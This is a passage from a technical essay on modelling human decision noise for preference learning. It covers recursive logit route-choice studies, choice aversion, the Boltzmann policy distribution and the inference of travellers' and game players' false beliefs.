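Transport researchers came to the soft-optimal model through economics. Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom proposed the recursive logit in *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set* (2013). In this model, a soft-optimal traveller chooses one street at a time. They showed that these choices are equivalent to a single softmax over whole routes, even though loops make the number of possible routes infinite. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) explains the connection with inverse reinforcement learning. Newer work still builds on the recursive logit, including *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (2025) and *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025).

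The loops are a problem because an undiscounted soft-optimal traveller may have no reason ever to arrive, as on the textbook cliff grid. Researchers prevent this by restricting the model. Ziebart and colleagues limit cycles by using a fixed set of good routes, and recursive-logit studies commonly give U-turns a large fixed penalty. Real drivers don't circle a town just to pass through more junctions, which suggests that the entropy bonus can't literally describe what they value.

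*Global path preference and local response* (Oyama, 2023) comes close to measuring how people value later choices. Oyama fitted a model to 410 walks through a network of 2,398 street segments in central Yokohama. The model has one β for the walker's present choice, fixed at 1, and another for the later choices in the walker's plan. The walker is soft-optimal if the two are equal, and in effect Boltzmann-rational if the second is very large.

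The fitted value of the second β was 1.28, with a standard error of 0.14. At that value, the planned bonus for having two equally good streets ahead is 0.54, compared with 0.69 for a soft-optimal walker. By this measure, the walkers were about four-fifths of the way from Boltzmann-rational to soft-optimal. But letting the second β vary raised the probability of walks outside the fitted sample by less than 1% on average. The model also has no setting that corresponds to a consistent-mistakes walker, so fitting it could not have shown that walkers foresaw their own errors.

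Oyama's main finding concerns a different failure of foresight. Walkers preferred streets with more visible greenery when they reached a junction, but the model fitted better when it assumed they ignored greenery further ahead. They may not have known where the green streets were, or may not have thought about them when planning. A learner that assumed they planned for greenery would estimate that a 10-point rise in the percentage of greenery in view was worth about 2 extra metres per 100 metres walked. The estimate is about 4 under the model in which walkers respond only to greenery visible at the junction. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the example shows how a learner can underestimate a preference by assuming too much foresight.

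Other versions of the recursive logit discount the future, so streets further ahead matter less. *A discounted recursive logit model for dynamic gridlock network analysis* (2017) compares Tokyo taxi trips from 4 March 2011 with trips from 11 March, the day of the great earthquake. Drivers discounted the future more heavily in the gridlock after the earthquake. In Oyama's walking data, discount factors between 0.96 and 0.99 per street fitted slightly better than no discounting, and lower ones fitted worse. Discounting reduces the weight of everything ahead, including any foreseen errors and any entropy bonus, so a low discount factor does not show which noise model is right.

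### Do travellers value extra options?

In the standard recursive logit, an extra road always makes a junction more attractive, so Knies and colleagues call its travellers "choice-loving". They estimated Fudenberg and Strzalecki's choice-aversion parameter κ from 1,832 car trips in Borlänge, Sweden. At κ = 0 the driver is soft-optimal, and at κ = 1 two equally good roads are worth no more than one. They also tried "link size", a correction that makes streets shared by many likely routes less attractive.

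| Model | Estimated κ | Average negative log-likelihood per trip (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive logit | fixed at 0 | 5.648 |
| With choice aversion | 0.20 | 5.627 |
| With link size | fixed at 0 | 4.874 |
| With both | 0.62 | 4.978 |

The estimate of 0.20 differs significantly from zero and implies that drivers value a choice between equally good roads at 80% of the soft-optimal bonus, much as in Yokohama. The estimate of 0.62 is less reliable. The model with both features is the same as the model with link size alone when κ is zero, so it should fit at least as well, but it fits worse. The search for its best parameters probably stopped too early.

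Even the lower estimate has another possible explanation. The standard model also subtracts 1.16 for every street, however short. The entropy bonus at a junction with three exits is at most log 3, or 1.10, so this penalty is enough to cancel it. The penalty could represent the real delay at a junction, or it could be correcting for a bonus that drivers don't feel. When Knies and colleagues added choice aversion, the penalty per street fell to 0.94 and the new term subtracted 0.22 at a three-exit junction, for the same total of 1.16.

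The estimate of κ therefore depends on how drivers treat junctions with more exits. These junctions may be slower to cross, and the fitted model left out turn angles and had no data on traffic lights. Drivers might avoid them to save time, whatever they think of having more options.

*A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis* (Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger, 2015) lets the amount of noise differ from street to street. According to Knies and colleagues, it found evidence that drivers choose more precisely where there are more exits. This greater precision would also shrink the bonus for extra options, even if drivers don't dislike having more of them.

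Correcting for overlap improved the fit by 0.77 per trip, compared with 0.02 for choice aversion. The correction moves the three-route example from equal thirds towards 50%, 25% and 25%. So in these data, how a model divides probability among similar routes matters much more than how drivers feel about having a choice. The same may be true of the Pittsburgh data, where neither model corrects for overlap.

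Road closures would give a more direct test. Suppose the 15-minute route from the driver's second junction closes, and the driver knows this before setting out. Only the 7-minute route remains, so all three noisy drivers turn into town on 45% of trips. The consistent-mistakes driver's rate rises from 38%, the soft-optimal driver's falls from 50%, and the Boltzmann-rational driver's stays the same.

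Knies and colleagues prove that choice-averse drivers can react in the same direction as the consistent-mistakes driver. In one of their networks, with κ = 1, closing one of three roads out of a junction makes every route that avoids the junction 8% less popular. So if a closure attracted traffic to a junction without changing congestion, that would count against the soft-optimal model, but it would not show whether drivers foresaw their mistakes or disliked having to choose.

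### Errors that repeat

All three models treat errors as independent, so none of them predicts that someone who makes a poor choice today is more likely to repeat it tomorrow. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person with three ways to walk to work, worth 4, 5 and 1. With β = 1, a softmax gives the second way a 72% chance each day. If the person takes the first way four days running, which has about a 1 in 200 chance under the softmax, the model still gives the second way a 72% chance on the fifth day.

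Their alternative applies the softmax to whole policies. The probability that a person follows policy π is proportional to exp(β J(π)), where J(π) is the policy's average total reward. Each person then keeps to one policy, so early actions help predict later ones. If a person has taken the first way for four days, there is a 73% chance under this model that they take it again on the fifth.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the idea on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which players cook and deliver soup together. They knew the reward, because the game scores deliveries, and predicted each action from the person's earlier actions in the same game. In all three kitchen layouts, the soft-optimal model, which they call "Boltzmann rationality", predicted no better than random guessing. With less than three minutes of data on a player, their own model did nearly as well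 as one trained on many other people's recordings.

The new model's success shows that people repeat themselves, but it doesn't show how they plan. The model could learn a player's habits during the game, while the soft-optimal model could not. It can also predict behaviour that looks like foresight in people who have none. In case (a) of the two-path example, each slip on the edge path reduces the reward by 10. If every person either always slips or never slips at a given step, there are 1,024 combinations of habits over ten steps, and all but one include a slip. If these combinations are equally common among people before the softmax takes rewards into account, only 0.3% of people take the edge path, even though none of them plan around errors. The figure is 73% under each of the three noisy models.

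Repeated errors also make repeated choices weaker evidence for a learner. In the earlier example, nine trips by the ring road and one through town gave odds of about 3,000 to 1 that the driver preferred the ring road, but that calculation assumed the trips were independent. If the driver chose the ring road once and then kept to it out of habit, the nine trips may be little more evidence than a single trip, which would give odds of only 2.7 to 1.

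### False beliefs about how the world works

People can also plan well for a world that differs from the real one. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, the game that Hong and colleagues also used. The players often crashed. Reddy and colleagues assumed that the players chose actions by a softmax over soft Q-values, but allowed their beliefs about the game's physics to be wrong. The players' actions were better explained by assuming they believed in a slower version of the game than by assuming they knew the real physics.

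The researchers then used the inferred beliefs to help the players. For each key press, the computer worked out where the player expected the craft to go and chose the action that would actually take it there. Players crashed significantly less often and landed successfully more often. This supports the inferred beliefs, but the help also slowed the craft by 30% on average, which may itself have made the game easier.

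In a simulated grid world, Reddy and colleagues gave a demonstrator false beliefs about where its moves would lead. A standard maximum-causal-entropy learner failed to infer the reward when it assumed that the demonstrator knew the true effects. The same learner succeeded once it had estimated the false beliefs from the demonstrator's behaviour on several tasks with known rewards. It needed more than one task because a belief that every action leads straight to the goal could explain any behaviour on a single task.

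False beliefs can also look like a lack of foresight. A Lunar Lander player who thinks the craft falls more slowly than it does will leave too little height for corrections. So will a player who knows the physics but expects to make no mistakes on the way down. A learner given only their descents may be unable to tell the two apart. If it leaves out either explanation, it may infer that the player cares little about crashing.
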